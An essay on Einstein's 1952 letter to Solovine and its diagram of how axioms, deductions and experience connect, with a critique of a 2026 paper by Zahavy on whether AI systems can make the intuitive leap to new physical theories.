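Einstein (1946), in *Autobiographical Notes*, published in 1949, named two standards for judging a theory. "External confirmation" is agreement with the facts. He warned that this test is less decisive than it seems, because physicists can often save a theory by adding artificial assumptions. "Inner perfection" is the naturalness or logical simplicity of the premises. He admitted that he could not define it exactly. Counting the axioms is not enough, because a physicist has to weigh qualities that have no common measure. He observed, however, that experts usually agree in their judgements. He also thought better of a theory if it was not an arbitrary choice from many similar ones.

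Asaph Hall's explanation of Mercury's orbit illustrates the difference between the two tests, though Einstein did not mention it in this connection. Newton's force weakens as 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the Sun. Hall changed this to 1/*r*²⁺ᵟ, with δ very small. In a nearly circular orbit, the perihelion then advances by about πδ radians per revolution. If δ is 0.00000016, this comes to 0.104 arcseconds, the amount Mercury requires. But Hall had chosen δ to fit Mercury, and his theory gave no other reason for that value. General relativity gives the same advance with no number to adjust. Studies of the Moon's orbit later ruled out Hall's value, so his law failed the external test as well.

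Einstein expected inner perfection to matter more in the future. As axioms move further from anything observable, physicists need longer calculations to reach a prediction they can check, so testing a theory against the facts takes longer.

### Principle theories and the place of induction

Four weeks before the Christmas article, Einstein (1919) divided physical theories into two kinds in *My Theory*, published in the London *Times*. A constructive theory explains complicated phenomena by means of simpler hypothetical parts, as the kinetic theory of gases explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. In a principle theory, physicists start from general observed facts and deduce conditions that every process must satisfy. Thermodynamics starts from the fact that nobody has ever seen perpetual motion, including an engine that would run just by cooling the sea. It follows that an engine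 working between 500 and 300 kelvin can convert at most 40 per cent (1 − 300/500) of the heat it absorbs into work, whatever its parts are made of.

Einstein thought that people understand phenomena only when they have a constructive theory of them, but that principle theories have more secure foundations. He classed relativity as a principle theory. Giovanelli traces Einstein's comparison of relativity with thermodynamics to a dispute in 1907 and 1908. Critics complained that Einstein had calculated how an electron's mass changes with speed without saying what an electron is made of. He answered that relativity, like thermodynamics, sets conditions that any model of the electron must meet.

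The distinction seems to conflict with what Einstein wrote at Christmas, when he listed thermodynamics among the theories that scientists had reached by a route almost opposite to induction. Yet the premise that perpetual motion never occurs is a generalisation from centuries of failed machines, and the equal fall of all bodies is one from many experiments. Einstein said in 1921 that the claims of practical geometry, the geometry of real rods, "rest essentially on induction from experience". Induction can therefore supply part of the content of the axioms.

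A theorist cannot use induction to choose which of many well-confirmed regularities to build on. In the 1914 address, Einstein said that even general laws abstracted from experience are useless to the theorist until he has found principles from which to deduce. Induction also does not justify extending a regularity far beyond the cases observed, which Einstein did when he applied the equivalence of gravity and acceleration not only to falling bodies but also to light and clocks.

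To develop special relativity, Einstein had to reconcile two principles that each had strong experimental support but seemed to contradict each other. He did this by giving up the assumption that distant events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all. Physicists had relied on this without recognising it as an assumption, so they could not have found the solution by collecting more examples of either principle.

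The arrow from experience to axioms in the 1952 diagram therefore covers at least two steps. Scientists first establish a general fact, often by induction. A theorist then makes that fact an axiom, and there is no rule for doing so. Zahavy is right that induction alone did not produce general relativity, but Einstein started from a fact that others had established by induction.

### The turn to mathematics

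Einstein changed his mind about what should guide the theorist's intuition. In the Planck speech of 1918, he said it rested on an understanding of experience. At Oxford in 1933, he said that "the creative principle resides in mathematics" and that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. He still held that experience might suggest the right concepts and was the only test of their usefulness in physics. But he now expected to find the laws of nature by looking for the simplest equations that a given kind of mathematical field can satisfy, and he presented his theory of gravity as a result of this method.

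Norton (2000) argues in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* that the young Einstein was quite hostile to this approach and learned it mainly from general relativity. By Norton's account, Einstein came to believe that he had lost three years by neglecting mathematical simplicity. Janssen and Renn suspect that this story served to justify his later search for a unified theory, a suspicion endorsed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Einstein had opened the Oxford lecture by advising his audience to judge theoretical physicists by their deeds, not their words.

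By that standard the new method did poorly. In the lecture, Einstein cited semivectors as a recent success. These were mathematical objects he had developed with his colleague Walther Mayer, and they seemed to explain why there are two elementary particles of opposite charge and different mass. Within about a year, Valentine Bargmann showed that the semivector equations could be split into the ordinary equations for the electron, and Einstein dropped the idea. He never found a unified theory that worked.

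Historians disagree about how deep the change went. Van Dongen (2013), in *Experiment and experience*, sees Einstein moving gradually from empiricism, which keeps close to what people can observe, to realism, which aims to describe a reality behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein's views stayed much the same all his life and neither label fits him. The editors of the *Collected Papers* likewise find little change after 1921. The outline of the cycle stayed the same, but his advice on how to find the axioms changed a great deal.

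In the *Autobiographical Notes*, Einstein applied the later advice to his own youth. He recalled that soon after 1900 he had despaired of finding the true laws "by means of constructive efforts based on known facts" and decided that he needed a universal principle like those of thermodynamics. He found it after ten years' thought about a paradox that had occurred to him at sixteen. If he chased a beam of light at the speed of light, he ought to see a wave standing still, but neither experience nor the accepted equations of electromagnetism allowed such a wave.

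He also described thinking in general as "free play with concepts", which people justify by how well it helps them make sense of their sensations. He had no doubt that most of it happens without words, and much of it unconsciously. In his view, a concept needs a word only if someone wants to communicate it. But he warned readers at the start that, at 67, he saw his past from a deceptive point of view, and he was 73 when he wrote to Solovine.

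## 1952: what the letter to Solovine says

Einstein drew his diagram to settle a disagreement that began over a translation. From about 1950, Solovine was translating a collection of Einstein's essays into French, and he questioned the points he disagreed with. For example, he disliked Einstein's use of "religious" to describe an attitude to science. Einstein replied on 1 January 1951 that he had found no better word for confidence in the rational nature of reality (*Letters to Solovine*).

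Early in 1952, Solovine objected that it was strange for Einstein to have called people's ability to comprehend the world a miracle in *Physics and Reality*. In his reply of 30 March, *On the Rational Order of the World*, Einstein (1952) explained that one should expect a chaotic world that thought cannot grasp. People could count on order only where they imposed it themselves, as when they arrange words alphabetically. Newton's theory of gravity revealed a different kind of order, because although people proposed its axioms, the theory could succeed only if the objective world was itself highly ordered.

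Anyone can alphabetise any list of words, even nonsense words, so we learn nothing about the language by succeeding. Newton's law could have failed, because people don't arrange the motions it predicts. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. A falling stone accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 3,600 times smaller, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Astronomers can work out the Moon's actual acceleration from the size of its orbit and its period of 27.3 days, and they get the same figure.

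Einstein assured his friend that he had not fallen into the hands of the parsons in his old age. Hentschel (1987), in *Einstein, Neokantianismus und Theorienholismus*, points out that Einstein had already used the word *Wunder*, or miracle, in a 1924 book review. Einstein applied it to the fact that people can order their experiences with systems of concepts and make correct predictions from them.

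The published volume has no letter from Solovine between 30 March and 7 May, so we can only guess his answer from Einstein's next letter. Solovine had accused Einstein of "two sins". One was an uncritical attitude to world government, which Solovine thought unattainable, and Einstein defended himself against that first. He then turned to "the epistemological question". He said Solovine had completely misunderstood him, conceded that he had probably expressed himself badly, and drew the diagram. He did not say what the misunderstanding was.

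### The drawing and the first three points

The drawing has a horizontal line at the bottom marked E, which Einstein labelled the variety of immediate sense experiences. A, the system of axioms, is at the top, and a row of deduced propositions, S, S′ and S″, lies between them. A curved arrow rises from the line on the left and ends at A. Straight lines run from A down to each S, and broken lines run from each S down to E. Hägele (2004), in *Einsteins Leitideen als Triebfeder und Begrenzung seiner Theorienbildung*, a lecture for physics teachers at the University of Ulm, gives the German text with a redrawn diagram. He calls it the EASE scheme, after the order in which the letters are read.

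Hägele also fits special relativity into the diagram, placing its two axioms at A and mass-energy equivalence among the results at S.

Einstein's first point is only that the experiences are given to us. Alone, this could be mistaken for the view of Ernst Mach, who held that science only orders sensations economically. But Einstein had told Michele Besso in 1948 that this view was Mach's weakness, because it left out the free, constructive part of forming concepts. Mach, he said, had thought "so to speak" that theories arise by discovery and not by invention. Einstein's March letter is even further from Mach's view, since in it he attributes an order to the objective world itself. Philosophers have argued over which school Einstein belonged to, and he expected them to. In a 1949 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a scientist must look to them like "a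 type of unscrupulous opportunist", who is a realist, an idealist or a positivist depending on which part of his work they examine.

In the second point, Einstein wrote that the axioms rest psychologically on the experiences. But he saw no logical path from the experiences to the axioms, only an intuitive connection that is always "subject to revocation".

For example, Einstein opened his 1905 paper on relativity with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving the magnet towards the coil produces the same current as moving the coil towards the magnet at the same speed. Physicists at the time explained the current by an electric field around the magnet if the magnet moved, and by a force on the wire, with no electric field, if the coil moved. Both explanations gave the right current. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein objected to having two explanations for one effect.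 He then assumed that, throughout physics, only relative motion matters. The magnet and coil suggested that principle but did not imply it, and a physicist who didn't mind having two explanations could have kept the old theory.

The third point concerns deduction. In 1946, Einstein published a short derivation of the equivalence of mass and energy, which Hägele reproduces. In it, a body of mass *m* at rest in empty space absorbs two equal flashes of light, one from the left and one from the right, with a total energy *W*.

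1. The flashes push equally from both sides, so the body stays at rest.
2. An observer who drifts downward at a low speed *v* sees the body moving upward at speed *v*, both before and after it absorbs the light.
3. To her the flashes arrive tilted slightly upward, at an angle whose sine is *v*/*c*. Rain slants for a runner in much the same way, and James Bradley found the effect in starlight in 1728.
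4. Light of energy *W* carries momentum *W*/*c*. The upward part of the two flashes' momentum is therefore 2 × (*W*/2*c*) × (*v*/*c*), or *Wv*/*c*².
5. The total upward momentum does not change, so *mv* + *Wv*/*c*² = *m*′*v*, where *m*′ is the mass afterwards.

The speed is the same on both sides, so the mass must have grown by *m*′ − *m* = *W*/*c*².

Einstein wrote that such derivations can lay claim to correctness. In the *Autobiographical Notes* he had called a proposition correct if it follows by the accepted rules of a logical system. Its truth depends on how well the whole system fits experience, so a correctly derived result can still be false.

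Deduction was also the step where Einstein's own work had stalled. On 12 February 1951 he told Solovine that he had completed his unified field theory but could not test it because the mathematics was too difficult, and that he expected this to remain so for many years. In 1952 he therefore had axioms from which he could derive hardly any statements that a physicist could check.

### The fourth point: "dog" and the second intuitive link

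The equation for mass and energy was easier to test. In Cambridge in 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired hydrogen nuclei at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. A lithium atom and a hydrogen atom together have a mass of 8.0238 atomic units, and two helium atoms have 8.0052. The difference of 0.0186 units corresponds to about 17.3 million electronvolts. Cockcroft and Walton measured about 17.2 million.

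But they saw only faint points of light on a coated screen, viewed through a microscope. They took each point to be the arrival of a helium nucleus, and judged its energy by how far such particles travelled through air. No rule of logic let them deduce a helium nucleus from a point of light.

Einstein's fourth point, which is easy to overlook, is about testing a theory by relating the deduced statements (S) to experiences (E). He wrote that this procedure, strictly considered, "likewise belongs to the extralogical (intuitive) sphere". As he had argued in *Physics and Reality*, the concepts in the statements have no logical relation to the experiences. In the diagram, therefore, only the lines from the axioms (A) to S stand for logic, while the curved arrow up to A and the broken lines from S down to E stand for links that logic does not supply.

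Einstein's example was the concept "dog" and the experiences that go with it. Suppose someone tries to make that link logical with a rule that whatever is furry, barks and wags its tail is a dog. To apply the rule, she has to know that the noise she hears is barking and that the thing she sees is a tail, and those words need connecting to her experience just as "dog" did. Logic leads only from statements to other statements, so at some point she has to attach a statement to something she sees or hears.

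Einstein wrote that the relation of the S to the E is, for practical purposes, much less uncertain than that of the A to the E. People who look at the same animal in daylight nearly always agree whether it is a dog, while physicists who know the same facts may defend opposite axioms. He added that the logical machinery would be worthless for comprehending reality if people could not match concepts to experiences with great certainty. He gave theology as an example, presumably because theologians can reason strictly from their premises without agreeing on which experiences would confirm them.

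Einstein's drawing may make the lower link look simpler than he believed it was. Each S has its own broken line, as if scientists could compare statements with experience one at a time. In the 1924 review that Hentschel discusses, Einstein sided with Duhem against that view. He imagined a theory with four parts, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, where without *C* the other three may imply nothing about experience. The Cambridge experiment fits this description, because the equation for mass and energy predicts nothing about points of light without the measured masses of the atoms and a law for how air slows a nucleus.

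The physicist Werner Heisenberg recalled Einstein making a similar point in Berlin in 1926. Heisenberg wanted to admit only observable quantities into his theory of the atom and believed he was following Einstein's example. According to the memoir that Hägele quotes, Einstein answered that the theory first determines what one can observe, because people need the laws of nature to infer the process behind a sense impression. Heisenberg published this more than forty years later, so the wording may be his own, but the idea agrees with the 1924 review. In the dog example, nobody notices the theory because everybody has learned it.

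The second intuitive link, between S and E, complicates Zahavy's use of the diagram. He argues that language models cannot make the step from E to A. But Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the axioms does not imply that no machine can reach them. Logic can't supply the comparison of S with E either, yet neural networks trained on photographs have told dogs from cats since the early 2010s without being given a definition of a dog. The two cases do differ, since people had labelled the photographs and nobody can label examples of an axiom that no one has thought of. Einstein, however, did not make this argument about training data.

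### Four faults in the English edition

Most English readers know the letter from Wade Baskin's translation, published in 1987. The translation departs from the German in four places, and each departure affects the meaning.

| German | Literal meaning | Baskin's English |
|---|---|---|
| "auf Widerruf" | subject to revocation | "re-turning" |
| "welche Ableitungen den Anspruch auf Richtigkeit erheben können" | derivations that can lay claim to correctness | "these statements can lay claim to exactness" |
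| "Die S werden mit den E in Beziehung gebracht" | The S are brought into relation with the E | "The A's are connected to the E's" |
| "viel weniger unsicher" | much less uncertain | "much less certain" |

The last of these reverses Einstein's meaning. A reader of the English would conclude that he thought the route to the axioms was more certain than people's ability to recognise a dog. The error is visible even without the German, because two sentences later Einstein requires "a high degree of certainty" of the same relation that is described as less certain in the translation. The *Autobiographical Notes* also support the German. Einstein wrote there that only the certainty with which people can connect concepts to sense experience separates scientific truth from empty fantasy.

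The English has the A's connected to the E's, but the German has S in place of A. On the English reading, the test would bypass the deduced statements (S), and there would be little reason to deduce them. The German also agrees with the rest of the paragraph, which in both languages is about the concepts in S.

"Exactness" is a smaller slip in the translation. Einstein wrote in German that the derivations can claim to be correct. The English makes the statements themselves seem exact, which would mean they were true or precise before anyone had tested them.

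"Re-turning" translates *auf Widerruf*, a phrase German officials use for a permit that remains valid until they withdraw it. Einstein meant that scientists hold their axioms in the same way, until they withdraw them. The English word loses this meaning and accidentally suggests a cycle.

### Holton and the letter J

Einstein called the link between E and A a *Zusammenhang*, or connection. His diagram has no J, and he did not write of a jump. The J and the word "jump" both appear to come from "Einstein's Model for Constructing a Scientific Theory" (1979), an essay by Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science at Harvard, in which the sequence runs E, J, A, S, E. Holton included the essay in a 1986 book on how modern science works. He used the image again in *Einstein, History, and Other Passions* (2000), where he argues that the best science depends on "great intuitive leaps of imagination".

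The new word, "connection", describes Einstein's work on general relativity better than "jump" does. A jump happens once and quickly, but a scientist can form a connection piece by piece over years, with deductions and tests along the way. Einstein took eight years to get from the falling observer to the axioms of general relativity, although the first idea may well have come in a moment.

Holton knew Einstein's papers unusually well. In *Thematic origins of scientific thought*, Holton (1988) recalls that Einstein's estate asked him to make the first survey of the archive in Princeton. He was also interested in what guides the intuition, which the letter leaves out. His answer was themata (singular thema), his term for deep preferences about what a good theory should be like. Historians usually describe scientific work by its empirical content, which comes from observation, and its analytical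 content, which comes from logic and mathematics. Holton added a third dimension, thematic content. Scientists cannot confirm or refute a thema by observation or derive it from logic, and they are often unaware of holding it.

Holton's list of Einstein's themata includes unity, symmetry, simplicity, causality and the continuum, the idea that nature varies smoothly rather than in separate steps. In the case of the magnet and the coil, no measurement contradicted the old explanations, and only someone who expected symmetry would have seen a problem in them.

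Holton used the same idea to explain why well-informed scientists disagree. In the 1920s, physicists had good evidence that light and matter behave like waves in some experiments and like particles in others. Some welcomed Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics as something they had long wished for, while others disliked it and wanted explanations in terms of separate units. Holton points out that both groups had the same data but differed over whether to treat nature as continuous. Niels Bohr proposed accepting both pictures as equally valid and complementary.

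In terms of the diagram, themata narrow the choice of axioms. Of the many laws that fit the rolling ball, for example, a physicist who values simplicity will try *d* = *t*² first. Themata explain how she chooses among laws she can already write down better than they explain how anyone thinks of a new law, since many physicists in 1905 valued symmetry but only Einstein gave up absolute simultaneity for it. Historians also identify a scientist's themata afterwards, from his successes and failures, and with a long enough list they can find one to fit almost any discovery.

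A thema can also mislead. The Greek astronomer Ptolemy, whom Hägele quotes, insisted on building the planets' paths from uniform circular motions because only these suited the nature of divine beings, and astronomers kept to circles until Kepler. Einstein's own preferences served him less well after 1925. In June 1950 he conceded to Solovine that immediate experience shows no exact determinism, but he still disputed whether the theory had to be statistical too. Most physicists thought quantum mechanics had shown that it did, and Einstein spent his last decades looking for a theory that was not.

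Holton added the themata, drawing on Einstein's other writings and his career. In the letter to Solovine, Einstein names nothing that guides the intuition. He also does not mention mental pictures, bodily feeling or thought experiments, so anyone who argues that the step from E to A depends on one of these needs evidence from elsewhere.

### A cycle of what?

The route through the diagram is a loop in the sense that it starts and ends on the line E. But Einstein drew no arrow from a failed test back to the axioms, and none of his four points deals with failure. Only the words "subject to revocation" hint at a second round, since they imply that scientists may have to withdraw their axioms and find others. He had been more explicit in the 1919 newspaper article, where he wrote that a single conflicting fact can refute a theory. "Discovery cycle" is a fair name for his view as a whole, but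 the repetition comes mostly from his other writings.

It is harder to decide whether the diagram describes discovery at all. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had attended Einstein's lectures in Berlin, distinguished the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist came to an idea, from the context of justification, which covers the reasons for accepting it. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he had found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery, since it is the chemical evidence that gives chemists a reason to believe in the ring.

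Reichenbach applied the distinction to Einstein in a 1949 essay, published in the same volume as the *Autobiographical Notes*. He had once asked Einstein how he found the theory of relativity, and Einstein had answered that he was strongly convinced of the harmony of the universe. Reichenbach did not dispute that this conviction had helped, but he thought it was not a concern for the philosopher of science, who, in words Holton quotes, is "not much interested in the thought processes" behind discoveries.

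Karl Popper had drawn a similar line in *Logik der Forschung* in 1934. He held that the act of inventing a theory neither needs logical analysis nor allows it, and he quoted Einstein's 1918 speech in support. Einstein wrote to him the following year that he too thought a theory could only be invented, not manufactured from observations. In another passage, which Hägele sets beside Einstein's, Popper wrote that scientists guess rather than know, and that an unscientific, metaphysical faith in laws waiting to be discovered guides their guesses. Both philosophers left the explanation of discovery to psychology, and on their view logic alone could not show that a machine is unable to discover anything.

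The diagram divides only partly into discovery (the curved arrow) and justification (the rest), because Einstein put an intuitive link on each side. Popper took a similar view in *Logik der Forschung*, where he argued that experiences can move a scientist to accept a statement such as "the pointer is at 5" but cannot justify it, any more than thumping the table could. In his account, scientists decide to accept such statements and can reopen the decision if someone doubts it. Einstein spoke of intuition where Popper spoke of decision, but both denied that the link between statements and experience is logical.

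Much of the letter reads more like a description of a finished theory than of a discovery. The exchange began with the question of why theories fit the world. Einstein wrote that the axioms "rest on" experience, which describes their relation to it rather than their origin. He ended by calling the "eternally problematic" connection between everything we think and what we can experience the essence of the matter. Some details do suggest discovery, since "psychologically" and "intuitive" concern somebody's mind and the arrow has a direction. Still, the letter seems to be chiefly about what connects a theory to experience. In his brief remark on discovery, Einstein denies that there is a logical path but does not describe the path that scientists take.

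Holton read Einstein's cycle as a model for constructing theories, as the title of his essay shows. He distinguished science as a public institution, with its tidy concepts and published proofs, from the private work that comes before, which is speculative and sometimes wordless. He refused to leave this private work to the psychologists because he thought historians could study it rationally from letters and notebooks. He cites Einstein's remark that science as a finished thing is the most impersonal thing people know, but that science in the making is as subjective as any other human effort.

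Einstein returned to the difference a year later, when he wrote to Solovine on 28 May 1953 about how his popular book on relativity should introduce geometry. He wanted to start from rigid bodies, although he knew that strictly speaking there are none. He admitted that nobody can derive concepts logically from experience without being open to criticism, but he thought the procedure unavoidable in teaching and useful in research. He wrote that unless one sins against logic, "one generally gets nowhere", and that nobody can build a house or a bridge without a scaffold that is not part of it.

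## January to July 2026: how Zahavy divides scientific work into stages

Einstein drew his diagram to separate the steps that logic covers from those it doesn't. Zahavy wanted to know which steps a language model can take. Over several sections of his paper, he assigned each step a kind of inference, matched it to a period of Einstein's work, and judged how far AI had come with it.

| Stage | Inference | Einstein's work | What Zahavy thinks AI can do |
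|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in data | Induction | None, because the data held too few surprises | LLMs have mastered it |
| Noticing that two theories conflict | Mostly deduction | The clash between Newton's instant gravity and field theories | A modern AI could plausibly notice it |
| The jump, E to A | Abduction | The equivalence principle, 1907 | LLMs cannot do it; systems with world models might |
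| Deriving consequences, A to S | Deduction | The search for field equations, 1913 to 1915, and Mercury's orbit | An LLM could plausibly do it if given the assumptions |
| Verification, S to E | None named | Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse | Deduction alone cannot do it |

The first two rows have no counterpart in the letter to Solovine, where Einstein drew no arrow for induction and did not discuss conflicts between theories. Zahavy needs the first row because many AI researchers think that discovery consists only of finding patterns.

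The paper's picture of the diagram is AI-generated, and the axioms in it are garbled. Zahavy jokes in the caption that this highlights how hard the jump is to automate. The garbling isn't evidence for his thesis, because copying a letter A into a drawing doesn't require a new axiom.

### Discovery as compression

The compression view, which Zahavy sets out to refute, comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2008 Schmidhuber proposed that scientists, artists and curious children are all trying to find shorter descriptions of what they observe. Suppose someone records 1,000 positions of a rolling ball at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. If she finds the law of its motion, she can store the law in perhaps 200 bits and a correction for each measurement in 3 bits, which shrinks the record to 3,200 bits. In Schmidhuber's theory, the pleasure of discovery comes from this reduction of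 16,800 bits and ends once the learner has achieved it, however good the law is.

Statisticians use a related rule, called minimum description length, to choose between theories. They prefer the theory that gives the smallest value of

length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory.

A more complicated theory makes the first term longer, so it has to save at least as much in the second.

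Zahavy grants that this approach works where data are plentiful, and cites a 2017 method by the mathematician Hayden Schaeffer for extracting equations from measurements. Applied to the temperature *u* along a metal bar, a method of this kind would work as follows:

1. A researcher records *u* at many places and times.
2. A program calculates a list of candidate terms from the record, such as *u*, *u*², the slope of *u* along the bar and the rate at which that slope changes.
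3. The program looks for a combination of terms that reproduces how fast *u* changes in time, with a penalty for each term it uses.
4. Nearly all the terms drop out. What remains is the heat equation, in which the temperature changes in proportion to the last term on the list.

The program finds the law in the data only because a person put the right term on the list. Given Mercury's positions and a list of possible force laws, the same program might have found Asaph Hall's slightly altered exponent. It could not have found curved spacetime unless somebody had already thought of including it. This objection to induction holds however large the old theory's error is. Zahavy devotes much less space to it than to his argument that the error was too small.

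He also warns that a system can predict well without finding the law behind the data, relying on an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a model on simulated orbits. It predicted the orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to new physics tasks. They concluded that such models behave as if they had learned rules of thumb for each task. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* adds that the systems did form a realistic model in the very simplest cases, but that this ability faded fast as the cases became more complex. The result supports Zahavy's point about learning from bare sequences, but it is less relevant to LLMs that have read Newton's laws and can state them.

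Another of his arguments has become less convincing. He doubted that a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, could invent new physics, because studies from 2024 had found that such models struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) that an OpenAI model had proved the roughly 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. Models may still learn multiplication poorly from examples alone, but that weakness is no longer a good guide to what they can do in mathematics.

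### How small was the error?

Zahavy's main argument against induction is that an AI trained to reduce its errors would have found Newton's "loss function to be near-zero". A loss function is the formula that turns a system's errors into one number. The training algorithm uses it to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each adjustable weight. Where the loss is flat at zero, the gradient is also zero, so the weights don't change.

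Whether Newton's error counts as near zero depends on how the programmer measures it. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, and Newton's theory gets the perihelion wrong by 43, or one part in 12.5 million, which would barely affect a score based on the percentage error in Mercury's position. But astronomers compare an error with the precision of their measurements, and a loss function weighted in this way would not have been near zero. Einstein gave the observed excess as 45 ± 5 arcseconds, nine times its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is a standard deviation and the errors follow the usual bell curve, chance would produce an excess that large less than once in a billion billion tries.

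The compression view supports Zahavy better. On the same assumptions, someone who uses Newton's theory needs about 58 more bits, or seven typed characters, to record Mercury's excess than someone who uses general relativity. Hall's exponent takes perhaps 20 bits to state, so adding it to Newton's theory would shorten the total description, but a full statement of the mathematics of curved spacetime would lengthen it. For these data, a compressing system would therefore have patched Newton's theory, roughly as Zahavy predicts.

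The equal fall of all bodies would have left such a system even less to compress. Physicists had already compressed centuries of experiments into one short statement, that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Einstein still wanted to know why they are equal, even though explaining it would barely compress the data further.

All this concerns a system that learns gravity from measurements, whereas a language model learns from text. Once the model is trained, a user can give it a problem unrelated to any error in its training. She might ask for a theory of gravity in which all bodies fall alike and no influence travels faster than light. Her request is then the reason to look beyond Newton, and whether the model can answer it is a separate question from what drove its training.

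*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes a small test of that ability. The researchers gave models problems with constraints that ruled out each model's usual answer, and several models switched to a correct one. The researchers divide a jump into four steps and tested the first two. They supplied the constraints themselves and leave open how a model might propose its own, which is closer to what Einstein did.

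Zahavy also applies the error argument to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores each version. He writes that AlphaEvolve "relies on a gradient", which Einstein lacked. Strictly, it needs only a score, though someone still has to decide what to score. A score is a weaker requirement than a gradient because it shows which of two programs is better but not how to improve either.

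### A conflict between theories as an error

In 1907 a physicist could have found and quantified a conflict between two theories with strong experimental support, without any new measurement. If the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton, but according to special relativity no effect could reach the Earth for about 499 seconds, the more than eight minutes that light takes to arrive.

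Zahavy accepts that Einstein was responding to a conflict of this sort, and he thinks an AI that searched the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find one, much as software flags faulty code. His claim that Einstein had no error signal is therefore true only if "error signal" means a mismatch between Newton's predictions and measurements. His example of a conflict is the one between the constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, but Einstein had already resolved that in 1905, and the problem that remained in 1907 was gravity.

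Unlike a gradient, which shows which way to adjust each weight, a contradiction shows only that at least one assumption is false. This difference supports Zahavy's point that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix."

He then gives away part of the fix too. The task of proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, he writes, "is fundamentally a deduction". In a field theory, each body changes the space immediately around it, and the change spreads outward at a finite speed. Newton's law for the gravitational potential φ around matter of density ρ is

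∇²φ = 4π*G*ρ,

where ∇²φ measures how φ at a point differs from its average nearby. The equation contains no time, so φ changes everywhere the moment ρ does. The simplest imitation of Maxwell adds a term for how φ changes in time:

∇²φ − (1/*c*²) ∂²φ/∂*t*² = 4π*G*ρ.

Changes in φ now travel at the speed of light. But this equation is an analogy and can't be deduced from Newton and Maxwell, because both could be right within their own domains and the equation could still be wrong. Maxwell had tried a different analogy in 1865, treating gravity as a field like the electric field. He gave it up because masses attract each other while like charges repel, which would give the gravitational field a negative energy he couldn't explain.

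If an AI can notice the conflict and also propose a field theory, the jump involves little more than the equivalence principle. The history supports this division. In 1905, two years before Einstein began working on gravity, Poincaré proposed a law of gravity that acts at the speed of light, and Gunnar Nordström later built a field theory along the lines of the equation above. Both saw the conflict, but neither went from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate to a claim about light and clocks.

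*Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (Leslie, 2026), a journalist's account of the paper, places the leap earlier. Leslie suggests that Einstein could not accept a universe with separate sets of rules for gravity and electromagnetism, and that this conviction led him to his idea. Software can flag a conflict without any such conviction. Near the end of his paper, Zahavy allows that an inventive AI may need strong prior beliefs about how the world should be, and he mentions Kepler's belief that the Sun was at the center. Such beliefs don't fit under deduction, although the conflict they would help resolve does.

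### Compressing the hypotheses

Zahavy gives three answers to a reply that a defender of the compression view can make, which is that Einstein was shortening the theory and not the data, since Newton needed two kinds of mass that happen to be equal and Einstein needed only one. First, simplicity is often visible only in hindsight. Second, Einstein tried tensors he later abandoned and equations that were wrong before he reached the final theory. Third, a system looking for short theories might prefer to add a planet to Newton's theory, because non-Euclidean geometry "increases complexity before it simplifies it".

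The first two answers prove less than he wants. A person aiming for a simple theory can write many complicated ones along the way. The simplification was also partly visible in 1907, since having one kind of mass was already simpler than having two.

His third answer is better, because the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. A physicist who already has the Ricci tensor can write the law for empty space as *R*ᵢₖ = 0. Without it, she has to write ten long equations or first develop the theory of curved spaces, which takes a textbook. A learner that accepts a change only if it shortens the description at once will never start developing that theory. But many search programs accept temporarily longer descriptions, and the objection doesn't apply to them. They still need a source of candidate theories, since minimum description length ranks theories without producing them.

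### Deduction and AlphaProof

Zahavy is much more optimistic about deduction, and he had helped to build one of the reasons. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system he worked on, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers *a* and *b* is even, a person or program would proceed roughly like this:

1. The assumptions state that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
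2. The goal is to find a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*.
3. The prover proposes *k* = *m* + *n*.
4. Lean checks that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) and accepts the proof.

AlphaProof combines a language model, which proposes steps like the third, with a search through sequences of those steps. It learned from millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Whenever it found a proof that Lean accepted, training made the model more likely to propose the steps in that proof. For a very hard problem, it also generated variations and trained on those first.

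The post *alphaproof and the imo* explains that this design is appealing because proofs in ordinary language may contain subtle flaws, while a verification program can tell whether a formal proof has gaps. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, though the post credits AlphaProof with all four. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but they took days over some problems, while pupils have hours.

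Hardly anyone disputes this part of Zahavy's argument. Farmer (2026) rejects Zahavy's main conclusion in *Abduction Without a Body?* but writes that "no one denies machines deduction".

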